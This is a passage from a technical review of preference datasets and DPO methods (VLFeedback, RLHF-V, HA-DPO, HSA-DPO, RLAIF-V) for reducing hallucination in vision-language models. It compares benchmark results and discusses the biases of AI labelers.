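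Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) provide the missing measurement in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*. They trained LLaVA 1.6-7B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each dataset, and separately on all of VLFeedback. Their *RLHF-V* pairs came from a later, larger release. Their hallucination score, MMHal-Bench-V, uses the MMHal-Bench questions but shows the image to the grader, GPT-4o, because the text-only grader sometimes penalised correct details missing from its reference answer. LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild rates open-ended answers, and recall here is the share of annotated objects that a description mentions.

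| Training of LLaVA 1.6-7B | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild | MM-Vet | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| 5,000 VLFeedback pairs | 3.00 | 83.1 | 43.2 | 68.0 |
| 5,000 *RLHF-V* pairs | 3.35 | 72.1 | 39.7 | 64.7 |
| All of VLFeedback | 2.99 | 90.6 | 43.9 | 66.7 |

The same trade-off appears with a different model, more pairs and a better grader. The human corrections reduced hallucination more, though some of that reduction came with a loss of detail and helpfulness. Using all of VLFeedback made open-ended answers much better but did not reduce hallucination further. It also lowered the score on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether objects are present, from 86.4 to 81.8. So more GPT-4V labels of this kind can't replace human corrections if hallucination is the only concern.

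This comparison does not show that people are better labelers, because the pairs also differ in how they were built. An *RLHF-V* pair consists of an answer and a lightly corrected copy, whereas a VLFeedback pair usually contains two unrelated answers. Amirloo and colleagues tested this difference by having GPT-4 insert hallucinations into preferred answers from VLFeedback to create the rejected ones. Training on 5,000 such pairs gave a score of 3.33 on MMHal-Bench-V, practically the same as training on the human corrections, although the MM-Vet score fell to 38.0. Most of the human advantage may therefore come from using pairs that differ only in their errors, which a model can also produce.

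Their reward models support the same conclusion. Models trained on VLFeedback chose the preferred answer in 81% to 82% of VLFeedback pairs they had not seen, but chose the corrected answer in only 53% to 54% of *RLHF-V* pairs. Training on GPT-4V's rankings was of almost no use for spotting a few wrong words in an otherwise identical answer. The low score may also reflect the reward models' limited ability to interpret images. Amirloo and colleagues built them from LLaVA.

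### GPT-4V's biases as a labeler

Across the 12 models in the pool, GPT-4V's average scores for visual faithfulness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.98. Li and colleagues suspect that an answer's apparent helpfulness influences GPT-4V's judgement of its faithfulness. Some of this correlation is to be expected, since better models tend to be both more accurate and more helpful, and false answers are unhelpful.

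But GPT-4V did not apply that reasoning consistently. It gave a helpfulness score of 5 to the answer about the clock, which it had judged false, and a 1 to the answer about the calf for the same supposed fault. When the helpfulness and faithfulness scores rise and fall together, averaging them seldom favors the less faithful answer, but the faithfulness score then adds little independent information about hallucination.

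GPT-4V also rates its own answers highest, with an average of 4.70 over the three scales, against 3.95 for the next best model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. *Silkie* acknowledged a possible bias, but the gap alone does not prove one. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out for text models that a judge may score its own answers higher because they are better, and that only a comparison with independent judgements can distinguish this from bias. GPT-4V does hallucinate less than the open models in the pool. In the scores *mDPO* cites, its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench is 28%, against 43% for Qwen-VL-Chat.

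Li and colleagues did not report human agreement separately for pairs that include GPT-4V's own answers, so the size of any bias toward them in VLFeedback is unknown. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in all the multimodal judges it tested, but relatively little in GPT-4o, GPT-4V's successor.

The averages warrant some caution. LLaVA-1.5-13B fell from second place in the 2023 version, with 3.98, to tenth in the 2024 version, with 3.06. The only instructions added in between were the 2,127 for red-teaming, far too few to explain such a fall.

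Self-preference may matter less for training than expected. In another experiment with inserted errors, Amirloo and colleagues compared training on preferred answers written only by GPT-4V with training on those written only by LLaVA-1.5-7B. The resulting models scored 3.02 and 3.01, respectively, on MMHal-Bench-V. If preferred answers from GPT-4V are no more useful for training, then GPT-4V's favoring its own answers wastes some labels but probably does limited damage, unless the rejected answer was more accurate.

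A preference for long answers is more worrying, because longer answers have more room for hallucinations. Li and colleagues concede that GPT-4V may favour verbose but inaccurate answers, and the barn pair looks like an example. Research on text models makes such a bias plausible. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), 10 of 12 text judges still favoured the longer answer more often than people did. The poor results of "longest as best" show that length does not determine GPT-4V's labels, but length could still decide many close comparisons.

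In *mDPO*, Wang and colleagues removed the images from 10,000 GPT-4V-labelled pairs and trained Bunny on the text alone. Its MMHal-Bench score was about the same as after training with the images, or slightly better. Bunny had apparently learned which kinds of answer GPT-4V tends to label as better, not whether an answer matches its image.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to DPO rather than the labels. Their alternative adds two terms. One makes the preferred answer more probable with the original image than with a cropped version, and the other discourages training from lowering that answer's probability. On the same pairs, this method reduced Bunny's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 58% to 42%, while ordinary DPO reduced it only to 56%. So the data are still useful with a method that makes the model use the image. However, neither new term uses the rejected answer, so the improvement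 doesn't show that GPT-4V ranked the answers correctly.

Later dataset builders have been more critical of the labels themselves. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) objects that GPT-4V had no reference answers for checking its verdicts, and that the order and style of the answers can influence them. Order is a real concern when one request contains all the answers to an instruction. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which shares lead authors with VLFeedback, is also more cautious than the earlier work. It warns that AI labels introduce systematic biases into tests of judge models. The samples it drew from VLFeedback came from a starting set of only 681, all of which people had verified.

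## Labels that combine human annotations, GPT-4 and trained detectors

Some preference datasets combine several sources of labels, so they are hard to classify as human, GPT-4V or open-model. In HA-DPO (hallucination-aware DPO), people supply facts about an image and GPT-4 uses them to judge a model's answer. *RLAIF-V* (Yu and colleagues) lists HA-DPO's labels as rule-based, while Li and colleagues attribute them to GPT-4. In HSA-DPO (hallucination severity-aware DPO), an open model learns from the verdicts of GPT-4 and GPT-4V and then takes over the labelling.

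Both methods create pairs by having a model correct a flawed answer, much as the *RLHF-V* annotators did by hand. The corrected version becomes the preferred answer.

### HA-DPO: judging an image from a list

*Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) started with 2,000 images from Visual Genome, a public dataset in which people drew boxes around parts of each image and captioned them. A VLM wrote a detailed description of each image. GPT-4 then received the description's numbered sentences and the list of captioned boxes, but not the image.

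The prompt describes the list as the ground truth. GPT-4 must label each sentence "hallucination", "correct" or "cannot judge" and give a reason. It must also rewrite the hallucinated sentences as if it were looking at the image, and leave the others unchanged. "Cannot judge" is meant for subjective remarks, such as those about mood or style, so the prompt has no suitable label for a factual statement that the list neither supports nor contradicts.

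One of the paper's examples, a picture of skiers, shows the problem. One sentence in the VLM's description mentions a snow-covered slope with trees behind it, and another mentions a blue sky with some clouds. GPT-4 marked both as hallucinations because no caption mentioned trees, sky or snow on the slope. Yet it had just accepted a sentence about a snowy slope because the captions described skiers on a snowy hill. The corrected description leaves out the trees and the sky and repeats details about goggles and ski poles. If the trees and the sky are in the photo, training on this pair teaches a VLM to avoid true statements about the background.

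HA-DPO's labels typically err because GPT-4 cannot distinguish an invented object from a real one that the annotators left out. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of these omissions while building their benchmark. They checked GPT-4's verdicts on about 250 sentences by hand and found 88.3% correct. After people added missing facts about the images, accuracy rose to 95.8%, and the share of "hallucination" verdicts that were false alarms fell from 11% to 2%. Most of the false alarms therefore came from gaps in the annotations.

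GPT-4 did not have these extra facts when it labelled the training data. If it judges each sentence with 88.3% accuracy and its errors are independent, it would judge all six sentences of a description correctly only 47% of the time. But a single false alarm among several valid corrections doesn't reverse the label.

The corrected description mixes GPT-4's sentences with the VLM's, so a model trained with DPO could learn to recognise GPT-4's style instead of accuracy. To prevent this, GPT-4 rephrased both versions three times without changing their content, producing 6,000 pairs of descriptions. It also turned descriptions into questions with a right and a wrong answer, adding about 10,000 pairs. When Zhao and colleagues skipped the rephrasing, the open model MiniGPT-4 began to repeat itself during training. Only 26% of the four-word sequences in its descriptions were distinct, compared with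 90% after training on rephrased pairs and 98% before this training.

### What HA-DPO improved

Zhao and colleagues trained three open models with DPO, which took at most an hour or two on eight GPUs. For MiniGPT-4, they added an imitation loss, weighted 0.5, on ordinary fine-tuning data to keep training stable. They tested the models on POPE, whose hardest ("adversarial") questions ask about objects that are missing from the image but often appear with the ones in it. They also introduced the Sentence-level Hallucination Ratio (SHR), the share of sentences in a model's descriptions that GPT-4 marks as hallucinated.

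| Model | POPE accuracy, adversarial (%) | "Yes" answers on those questions (%) | SHR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 51.3 → 75.7 | 98.4 → 52.7 | 47.3 → 44.4 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 74.5 → 80.7 | 69.4 → 55.4 | 51.2 → 49.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.8 → 81.5 | 60.9 → 56.2 | 36.7 → 34.0 |

MiniGPT-4's large gain on POPE overstates its improvement. The right answer to half of the questions is "yes", but the original model answered "yes" to almost all of them. Training corrected this bias but reduced the share of hallucinated sentences in the model's descriptions by only about three percentage points. The gains on SHR are small for all three models, even though SHR resembles the training data. Its images also come from Visual Genome, and GPT-4 is again the judge, this time with the extra human facts.

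The paper also presents HA-DPO as improving general ability. MiniGPT-4 did improve on MME, but LLaVA-1.5's cognition score fell from 356 to 314. Li and colleagues later found slight losses for LLaVA-1.5 on all five general measures they used.

Other teams' tests of how HA-DPO affects hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B seem to conflict. Yu and colleagues found that it reduced the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 54.5% to 39.9%. Li and colleagues found that it lowered the MMHal-Bench score from 2.42 to 2.24, which means more hallucination or less informative answers. Three later papers give further figures: *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) and *PEA-DPO* (2026).

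| Source of the figures | Object HalBench, response level (%, lower is better) | MMHal-Bench score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues (*RLAIF-V*) | 54.5 → 39.9 | 1.86 → 1.98 |
| Li and colleagues (*VLFeedback*) | not tested | 2.42 → 2.24 |
| Peng and colleagues | 52.7 → 37.0 | not tested |
| *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* | 54.7 → 38.2 | 2.18 → 1.97 |
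| *PEA-DPO* | 53.6 → 39.9 | 2.11 → 1.97 |

The improvement on Object HalBench is consistent, at 14 to 17 points. On MMHal-Bench, scores rise in some papers and fall in others, and the main reason seems to be the starting score. The same original model scores from 1.86 to 2.42, a range three times as large as the drop Li and colleagues found. Different versions of the GPT-4 grader or different settings for generating answers could cause this. The last two papers in the table also report identical AMBER scores for HA-DPO, so they probably took them from one earlier test. If so, their "before" and "after" scores may not come from the same test run.

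Part of the conflict may be real. Lists of what is in an image are well suited to exposing false objects, the only errors that Object HalBench counts. MMHal-Bench also covers other errors and rewards informative answers, so a model that had learned to leave out the background could improve on Object HalBench and get worse on MMHal-Bench. But this effect looks small, because *PEA-DPO* reports that the model mentioned 49.8% of annotated objects on AMBER after training, down from 51.0% before.

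The human evaluation in *RLAIF-V* is the best evidence that the improvement isn't limited to one automatic metric. People found hallucinations in 53.4% of the HA-DPO model's MHumanEval answers and 67.1% of the original model's, a difference of 20 answers out of 146. HA-DPO's labels therefore reduce hallucination, but MMHal-Bench is too noisy to show whether they help or harm on its broader range of questions.

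### HSA-DPO: an open detector trained on GPT-4's verdicts

HA-DPO needs human captions and GPT-4 for every new image. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) used the captions and GPT-4 only to train an open model, which could then label any image.

They began with 6,000 answers that might contain hallucinations. Of these, 5,000 described an image, and GPT-4 judged each sentence using Visual Genome annotations without seeing the image, as in HA-DPO. The other 1,000 answered questions that require reasoning, and GPT-4V judged their sentences with the image. Each hallucination got a type (object, attribute or relationship), a reason and a severity score from 1 (a minor detail) to 3 (a fabrication that changes the whole scene).

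Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned InternVL-Chat-Plus-v1.2, an open VLM, to give the same kind of verdict without the annotations. This detector marks the errors in new answers, and LLaVA rewrites the answers to remove them.

On MHaluBench, a benchmark for hallucination detectors, the detector classified 85.6% of claims correctly, compared with 79.3% for GPT-4V alone and 81.9% for GPT-4V with visual tools. Xiao and colleagues also tested the detector on 150 text segments that people had labelled. It matched the human label in 87.3% of cases, with a margin of error of about five points, while GPT-4V matched it in 63.3%.

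In the second test, GPT-4V's main error was flagging accurate segments as hallucinated. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged 134 of the 150 segments, including 54 of the 69 accurate ones. A different prompt might have reduced these false alarms. The detector wrongly flagged 10 accurate segments and missed 9 of the 81 hallucinated ones.

The detector can outperform GPT-4V because most of its training labels came from GPT-4 using human annotations, which include facts that GPT-4V might miss in the image. But it inherits the gaps in those annotations. Random omissions should partly average out over thousands of sentences. If annotators regularly skip the sky, however, GPT-4 will regularly mark it as a hallucination, and the detector may learn to do the same even when the sky is visible.

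### Severity weights and training results

HSA-DPO changes the DPO loss so that answers with worse hallucinations have more influence:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta S \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right], \qquad S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the severity score of sentence $j$ in the rejected answer, with 0 for an accurate sentence, and $T$ is the number of sentences. If the only error in a five-sentence answer is an invented person, with a severity of 3, $S$ is 0.6. If the only error is a wrong colour, with a severity of 1, $S$ is 0.2. The rejected term therefore has three times as much weight for the invented person as for the wrong colour, though both weights are below the 1 used in ordinary DPO.

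Xiao and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-13B on these pairs and on several alternatives:

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-13B | Object HalBench, response level (%) | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination (%) | AMBER objects mentioned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 36.4 | 51.0 |
| Rewriting without the detector | 42.1 | 32.4 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4V feedback on whole answers | 17.0 | 27.3 | 53.6 |
| Detector and rewriting, ordinary DPO | 6.7 | 15.5 | 47.8 |
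| Detector and rewriting, severity weights | 5.3 | 13.4 | 47.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the detector. When LLaVA rewrote answers without information on where the errors were, training on those rewrites hardly helped. The severity weights lowered the Object HalBench hallucination rate by only 1.4 points, or about four answers in 300.

The size of the improvement on AMBER is less certain. The starting rate of 36.4% matches the one *PEA-DPO* gives for the smaller 7B model, whereas Peng and colleagues report 31.9% for the 13B model. The paper's abstract also gives relative reductions of 76.3% on Object HalBench and 36.1% on AMBER, but the rates in its results work out to reductions of 89% and 63%.

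Some of the improvement comes from the trained model saying less, since its answers were about a fifth shorter and mentioned fewer of the objects in the AMBER images. On MMHal-Bench, its score rose only from 2.42 to 2.61, and 48% of its answers still contained a hallucination. Xiao and colleagues also found little improvement on relations and actions, which they attribute partly to the preference data containing few relationship errors. The method also worked on a second model, Qwen-VL-Chat, lowering its hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 36.0% to 11.0%.

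### Rewriting and the model's own style

In both methods, the VLM learns from preferred answers that another model wrote at least in part. Peng and colleagues object that rewriting creates a mismatch between the training data and the model's own output. They instead sampled several sentences from the model being trained and used two open object detectors to find pairs of accurate and hallucinated ones. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) also describes such on-policy data as the key to using DPO against hallucination.

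To test their objection, Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite both sentences in each of their own pairs. After training on the rewritten pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a hallucination rate of 4.8% on Object HalBench and scored 31.3 on MM-Vet, compared with 4.3% and 32.6 for the original pairs. These losses fit the objection, but half a point on Object HalBench is only one or two answers. A mismatch in style can therefore explain little of the gap between their method and HA-DPO, which had a hallucination rate of 37.0% in the same comparison.

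The test may understate the problem for HSA-DPO, where only the preferred answer is rewritten text. MiniGPT-4 broke down when trained on pairs without rephrasing, which shows how much harm a change of style in only one answer can do. HSA-DPO avoided such a breakdown, perhaps because its rewriter was a LLaVA model, closely related to the one being trained. It may still have reduced the model's general ability. Peng and colleagues report an MM-Vet score of 33.7 for the HSA-DPO model, against 36.0 for the original LLaVA-1.5-13B.

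Yoon, Song and Park (2025) raise a different objection in *Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination*. Training on whole answers, they argue, teaches the model about words that have nothing to do with the error. If an answer gives the time on a clock as 11:20 instead of 15:26, only the time needs to change. HA-DPO's rephrasing stops style from revealing the label, but it makes this problem worse by adding noise to every pair. GPT-4 rephrases the two answers separately, so most of the wording can differ and the few words that matter are a small part of the difference, whereas the accurate words in an *RLHF-V* pair largely cancel out.

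Yoon and colleagues restrict the loss to the wrong words and their corrections, and train the model to use the part of the image that caused the error. In their tests, this method reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with a false object from 66.8% to 20.1%, while HA-DPO reduced it to 37.2%. The two methods used different training pairs, so the narrower loss may not account for the whole difference.

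Rewritten pairs can still complement other data. When Peng and colleagues added 6,000 of their pairs to HA-DPO's, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 37.0% to 8.0%. Their full dataset alone gave a lower rate of 4.3%, but the combined data gave an MM-Vet score of 33.5, higher than either dataset alone.

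## The case for open-model labels

HSA-DPO moved the labelling to an open model, but that model first had to learn from GPT-4 and GPT-4V. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues try to do without a stronger teacher. They regard GPT-4V labels as a temporary solution, because they pass on a stronger model's abilities and so help only while a stronger model exists. As open models catch up, developers will need labels from a model of about the same ability, or even from the model being trained. Yu and colleagues also consider human annotation too laborious to cover all the ways in which a model goes wrong.

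Open models are poor at scoring whole answers. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the task, because a long answer contains many statements and its structure makes the false ones harder to spot. Checking a single statement, such as whether a clock reads 11:20, is much easier. They argue that a model no stronger than the model being trained can label well if every question it has to answer is that simple.

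### From sampled answers to preference pairs

The questions come from seven public datasets, which cover everyday photographs, films, landmarks and text in images, and from the description prompts in *RLHF-V*. The model in training answers each question several times under identical settings. Suppose the image is the photograph of the small black dog watching television, and the model gives three answers (these answers and the probabilities below are invented):

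- A: A small black dog on the living room floor is watching television.
- B: A small brown dog on the living room floor is watching television.
- C: A small black dog on the living room floor is watching television. A second dog is sitting to the left of the television, and a person is sitting on the sofa.

A text-only language model then splits each answer into claims, leaving out opinions, and turns each one into a yes/no question. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3 8B, for each task on 2,000 examples from the larger Llama 3 70B.

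The labeler is a VLM that receives the image and one question at a time. It doesn't have to write a verdict. A program reads off the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" as its reply, and rejects the claim if "no" is more probable. Some of the claims in answer C might come out like this:

| Question to the labeler | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the dog black? | 0.91 | 0.08 | accepted |
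| Is the dog on the living room floor? | 0.88 | 0.10 | accepted |
| Is a second dog sitting to the left of the television? | 0.31 | 0.66 | rejected |
| Is a person sitting on the sofa? | 0.44 | 0.52 | rejected |

An answer's score is the number of its rejected claims with a minus sign:

$$S(y) = -\,n_{\text{rej}}(y), \qquad n_{\text{rej}}(y) = \text{number of claims in } y \text{ with } p_{\text{no}} > p_{\text{yes}}$$

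If the labeler makes no mistakes, A scores 0, B scores −1 and C scores −2. Only answers with different scores can form a pair, so the candidates are A over B, A over C and B over C. To save training time, Yu and colleagues keep at most two randomly chosen pairs per question, which they found reduced performance only slightly. Every claim counts equally, so an answer with one wrong colour would tie with an answer that has one invented dog, whereas HSA-DPO's severity scoring would give them different scores.

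Counting rejected claims lets the method work even with a weak labeler. Suppose a labeler never rejects a true claim but rejects only half of the false ones, at random. If it compares an answer with three false claims to an answer with one, the two tie 25% of the time and produce no pair. The more accurate answer has fewer rejected claims 69% of the time and more 6% of the time, so about 92% of the resulting pairs have the right label. Real labelers also reject true claims, and their errors aren't random, but the example shows how mediocre labels on claims can still produce good comparisons of answers. Human evaluators accepted 96.7% of the pairs in *RLAIF-V* and 92.3% of GPT-4V's pairs, on a measure that counts ties as successes.

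Scoring answers by the number of rejected claims worked much better than scoring them by the proportion rejected, though the proportion might seem fairer to long answers. Scoring by proportion ranks an answer with two rejected claims out of ten above an answer with one out of four. Training on pairs ranked by number gave a response-level hallucination rate of 13.3% on Object HalBench and 41.8% on MHumanEval, compared with 27.1% and 53.4% for pairs ranked by proportion.

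Plain counts have the opposite fault of favouring answers that say little, because every extra claim is another chance of rejection. "A dog is watching television" would beat a rich description with a single error. The October 2025 version of the paper deals with this through a length filter, which the first version of May 2024 doesn't mention. Yu and colleagues drop pairs whose preferred answer is too short, until preferred and rejected answers differ in length by less than one word on average, though individual pairs can still differ by more.

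### Four rounds of training

As a model trains, its mistakes change, and pairs made from its earlier answers gradually stop matching them. Yu and colleagues therefore train in four rounds. In each round, the current model answers 4,000 new questions, the labeler checks the claims in its answers, and the model trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. At two pairs per question, this gives at most 8,000 pairs per round and 32,000 in total.

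In the first version, Yu and colleagues compared this schedule with a single run of DPO on fixed data, using the 12-billion-parameter model OmniLMM. The model from the single run soon stopped improving, while the model trained in rounds kept hallucinating less and winning more comparisons with GPT-4V.

The labeler stays the same in all four rounds, so when OmniLMM labels its own answers, the original model labels answers from later, better-trained versions of itself. The labeler's errors can't grow from round to round, but it doesn't get better at spotting errors either.

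### Three labelers, two ways of labelling

Yu and colleagues tested whether simpler questions make the difference by training LLaVA-1.5-7B on labels from three open models, one of which was LLaVA-1.5-7B itself. Each model labelled in two ways, by scoring whole answers directly and by checking claims.

| Labeler | Object HalBench (%), direct scoring | Object HalBench (%), claim-level | AMBER accuracy (%), direct scoring | AMBER accuracy (%), claim-level |
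|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.4 | 39.5 | 54.5 | 77.4 |
| OmniLMM 12B | 46.7 | 33.0 | 57.5 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 58.4 | 20.6 | 74.5 | 80.5 |

Before training, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a response-level hallucination rate of 53.6% on Object HalBench and an accuracy of 73.5% on AMBER. Training on claim-level labels improved both figures, whichever labeler produced them. Training on direct scores from the two smaller models slightly reduced false objects in descriptions but lowered accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions to not much better than guessing.

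The best support for the thesis comes from using LLaVA-1.5-7B as its own labeler. On the same kind of answers, its hallucination rate fell 14 points when it checked claims and only 5 when it scored whole answers. The larger drop brought the rate to 39.5%, about what HA-DPO achieved with GPT-4 and human captions.

LLaVA-NeXT 34B is the odd case, with the worst Object HalBench result as a direct scorer and by far the best as a claim checker. Yu and colleagues don't explain this. The direct-scoring prompt, which requires separate scores from 0 to 3 for hallucination and helpfulness, suggests a possible reason. On the hallucination scale, an answer earns one point if it contains no absent objects, another if attributes and positions are right, and a third if relations are right, so it loses the same point for one invented object as for five. Most long descriptions contain some error of each kind,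 so many would get similar hallucination scores, and helpfulness would decide which answer is preferred. The helpfulness scale rewards detailed and comprehensive answers, which have more room for false objects. A more capable model may apply that scale more consistently, and so train the student model more effectively to write long, unreliable descriptions.

This is conjecture, and the figures may have simpler explanations. A rise from 53.6% to 58.4% is about 14 answers in 300, which could be chance. The later version of the paper gives 53.1% for direct scoring, apparently with the same labeler, against a starting rate of 54.5%. On AMBER, the 34B model was the best direct scorer of the three. It is safer to conclude that the 34B model's direct scores were almost useless than that they did harm.

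It is also unclear why the 34B model was the best claim checker. It was the largest of the three models, but they come from different families, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of size. It was less accurate than OmniLMM on AMBER's yes/no questions about images (81.4% against 86.5%), but scored much higher on MMStar, a test of broad visual ability (51.6% against 39.7%). Claims from real answers cover more than AMBER's objects, attributes and contacts, so broad ability may matter more for checking them.

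The test also changed two things at once. Direct scoring asked about helpfulness as well as hallucination, while claim-level labelling asked only about hallucination, so some of the advantage may come from dropping helpfulness rather than from splitting answers into claims. Scoring whole answers for hallucination alone would separate the two effects, but Yu and colleagues did not report such a test.

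### The trained models

For the main results, Yu and colleagues trained two models through all four rounds. LLaVA-NeXT 34B labelled the answers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and OmniLMM labelled its own. They used a version of OmniLMM without earlier preference training, so human preferences couldn't enter by that route. The October 2025 version gives these hallucination rates, with AMBER accuracy in the last column:

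| Model | Object HalBench, response level (%) | MHumanEval (%) | MMHal-Bench (%) | AMBER accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, labelled by LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 54.5 → 10.5 | 67.1 → 44.5 | 63.5 → 32.3 | 73.5 → 76.8 |
| OmniLMM 12B, labelled by itself | 19.4 → 4.5 | 52.7 → 35.6 | 36.5 → 32.3 | 86.5 → 88.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 12.6 | 53.4 | 34.4 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4V | 13.6 | 45.9 | 28.1 | 83.4 |

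LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated less after training than LLaVA-NeXT 34B, the model that labeled its training data. The difference is only about six answers in 300 on Object HalBench, but it is 13 in 146 on MHumanEval, which human reviewers check. A model that only imitated LLaVA-NeXT 34B would be unlikely to surpass it. LLaVA-1.5-7B could do so because its labels rely on the larger model's ability to check statements, which may well be better than its ability to write reliable descriptions.

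The main claim is that open-model labels can make a model more trustworthy than GPT-4V. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, human checks show what is effectively a tie, since 44.5% and 45.9% differ by two answers. OmniLMM's lead of 15 answers is more convincing. But GPT-4V hallucinated less on MMHal-Bench and remained more useful. Yu and colleagues also built a benchmark called RefoMB, in which GPT-4 reads a long description of an image and compares a model's answer with GPT-4V's. On its development set of 99 questions, the trained OmniLMM had a win rate of 58.1% for trustworthiness but only 28.3% overall.

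The May 2024 version of the paper by Yu and colleagues reported hallucination rates on MHumanEval of 29.5% for the self-labelled OmniLMM and 37.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, six or seven points lower than in the later version. Differences in testing may explain part of the gap, since the untrained models' scores also changed, by two points each. The length filter may explain some of the rest, because a model that can't learn to give shorter answers has more opportunities for error. Neither version shows a loss of general ability. In the later one, MMStar scores rose from 33.3% to 35.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 39.7% to 40.9% for OmniLMM.

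The labels have a second use after training. DPO leaves an implicit reward in the trained model, and Yu and colleagues use it to choose the best of several answers:

$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{T}\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by $T$ counteracts a preference for short answers. When the OmniLMM reward was used to pick from 64 answers by the original LLaVA-1.5-7B, the chosen answers were 7.7 words shorter than average without the division and 3.9 words longer with it. Choosing from 16 of its own answers lowered the trained OmniLMM's hallucination rate on MHumanEval from 35.6% to 29.5%. Choosing from 32 answers lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate from 44.5% to 39.7%. This requires generating 16 or 32 times as much text.

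### Can a model see its own blind spots?

One objection to self-labeling is that a model that misperceives something when it writes should misperceive it again when it checks. Suppose OmniLMM mistakes the dog on the television screen for a cat. If all its answers mention a cat, the labeler accepts the claim every time, so it makes no difference to the scores and the model learns nothing about it. If one answer correctly mentions a dog, the labeler rejects that claim. Other things being equal, an answer that mentions a cat is then preferred, and training strengthens the mistake.

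But many hallucinations are not of this kind. By human verdicts on MHumanEval, self-labelling removed hallucinations from a net 25 or so of 146 answers, so OmniLMM must have identified many of its own errors when asked about them. One plausible reason is that a sampled answer sometimes contains a word to which the model assigns low probability, and a direct question can expose the error. Another is that a separate question leaves out the rest of the answer, where mentioning a sofa, for example, may have led the model to add a person sitting on it.

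The test of three labelers gives a rough idea of how much a model misses when it labels its own outputs. LLaVA-1.5-7B's own claim-level labels lowered its Object HalBench rate by 14.1 points, while labels from LLaVA-NeXT 34B lowered it by 33.0. Self-labeling achieved a little over two fifths of the reduction from the stronger open labeler. Blind spots, defined as errors that a model of the same general ability but different training would catch, explain at most the remaining 18.9 points in this comparison, because the 34B model is also better at many visual tasks.

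OmniLMM may be weak at reading text in images. Self-labelling raised its win rate for trustworthiness from about 45% to 56% across all 360 RefoMB questions, but the rate stayed at 32% on the 39 questions about text. A model that misreads a sign will probably misread it again when it checks the claim. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which used an outside labeler, improved from 29% to 34% on the same 39 questions, a difference of only about two questions.

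Yu and colleagues also used the pairs from OmniLMM's first round to train four other models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B. Hallucination fell in all four, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM. The labels therefore contain real information about images, not just OmniLMM's biases, though this can't rule out blind spots that all these models share. Adding HA-DPO's or *RLHF-V*'s pairs to the open-model pairs reduced hallucination further. Those pairs may supply facts missing from the open-model labels, or they may help because they are more varied.

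The objection therefore still holds in part. A model can remove a good share of its hallucinations with its own labels, but people still found hallucinations in 35.6% of OmniLMM's answers, and nobody has measured how many of those the model can't detect. Developers with access to a stronger open model have good reason to use it for labeling.

### Later models trained with the recipe

*MiniCPM-V* (2024) describes a series of small open models designed to run on phones and names the open models used as labelers for two of them. OmniLMM 12B checked the claims of MiniCPM-V 2.0, which has 2.8 billion parameters, and LLaVA-NeXT 34B checked those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which has 8.5 billion. Each labeler was about four times as large as its student, so neither case is an example of self-labeling or of labeling by a model of similar size.

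The training set was small: 6,000 pairs from 3,000 images, with ten sampled answers per question. MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5's hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 13.1% to 10.3%, a drop of about eight answers in 300. Its average over 11 general benchmarks rose slightly, from 64.5 to 65.1. The drop in hallucination rate is far smaller than LLaVA-1.5-7B's 44 points. Some of that difference is expected, because a model that starts at 13.1% has few false objects to remove.

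Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MiniCPM-V 4.5*, extended the method to video. They also used claim-level checks to filter out untrustworthy examples of step-by-step reasoning before fine-tuning. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model had a hallucination rate of 9.3% on Object HalBench, compared with 17.0% for the much larger Qwen2.5-VL 72B and 11.3% for InternVL3, an open model of similar size. They credit the RLAIF-V stage for the low rate but give no results for the model without it, so how much it contributed is unknown.

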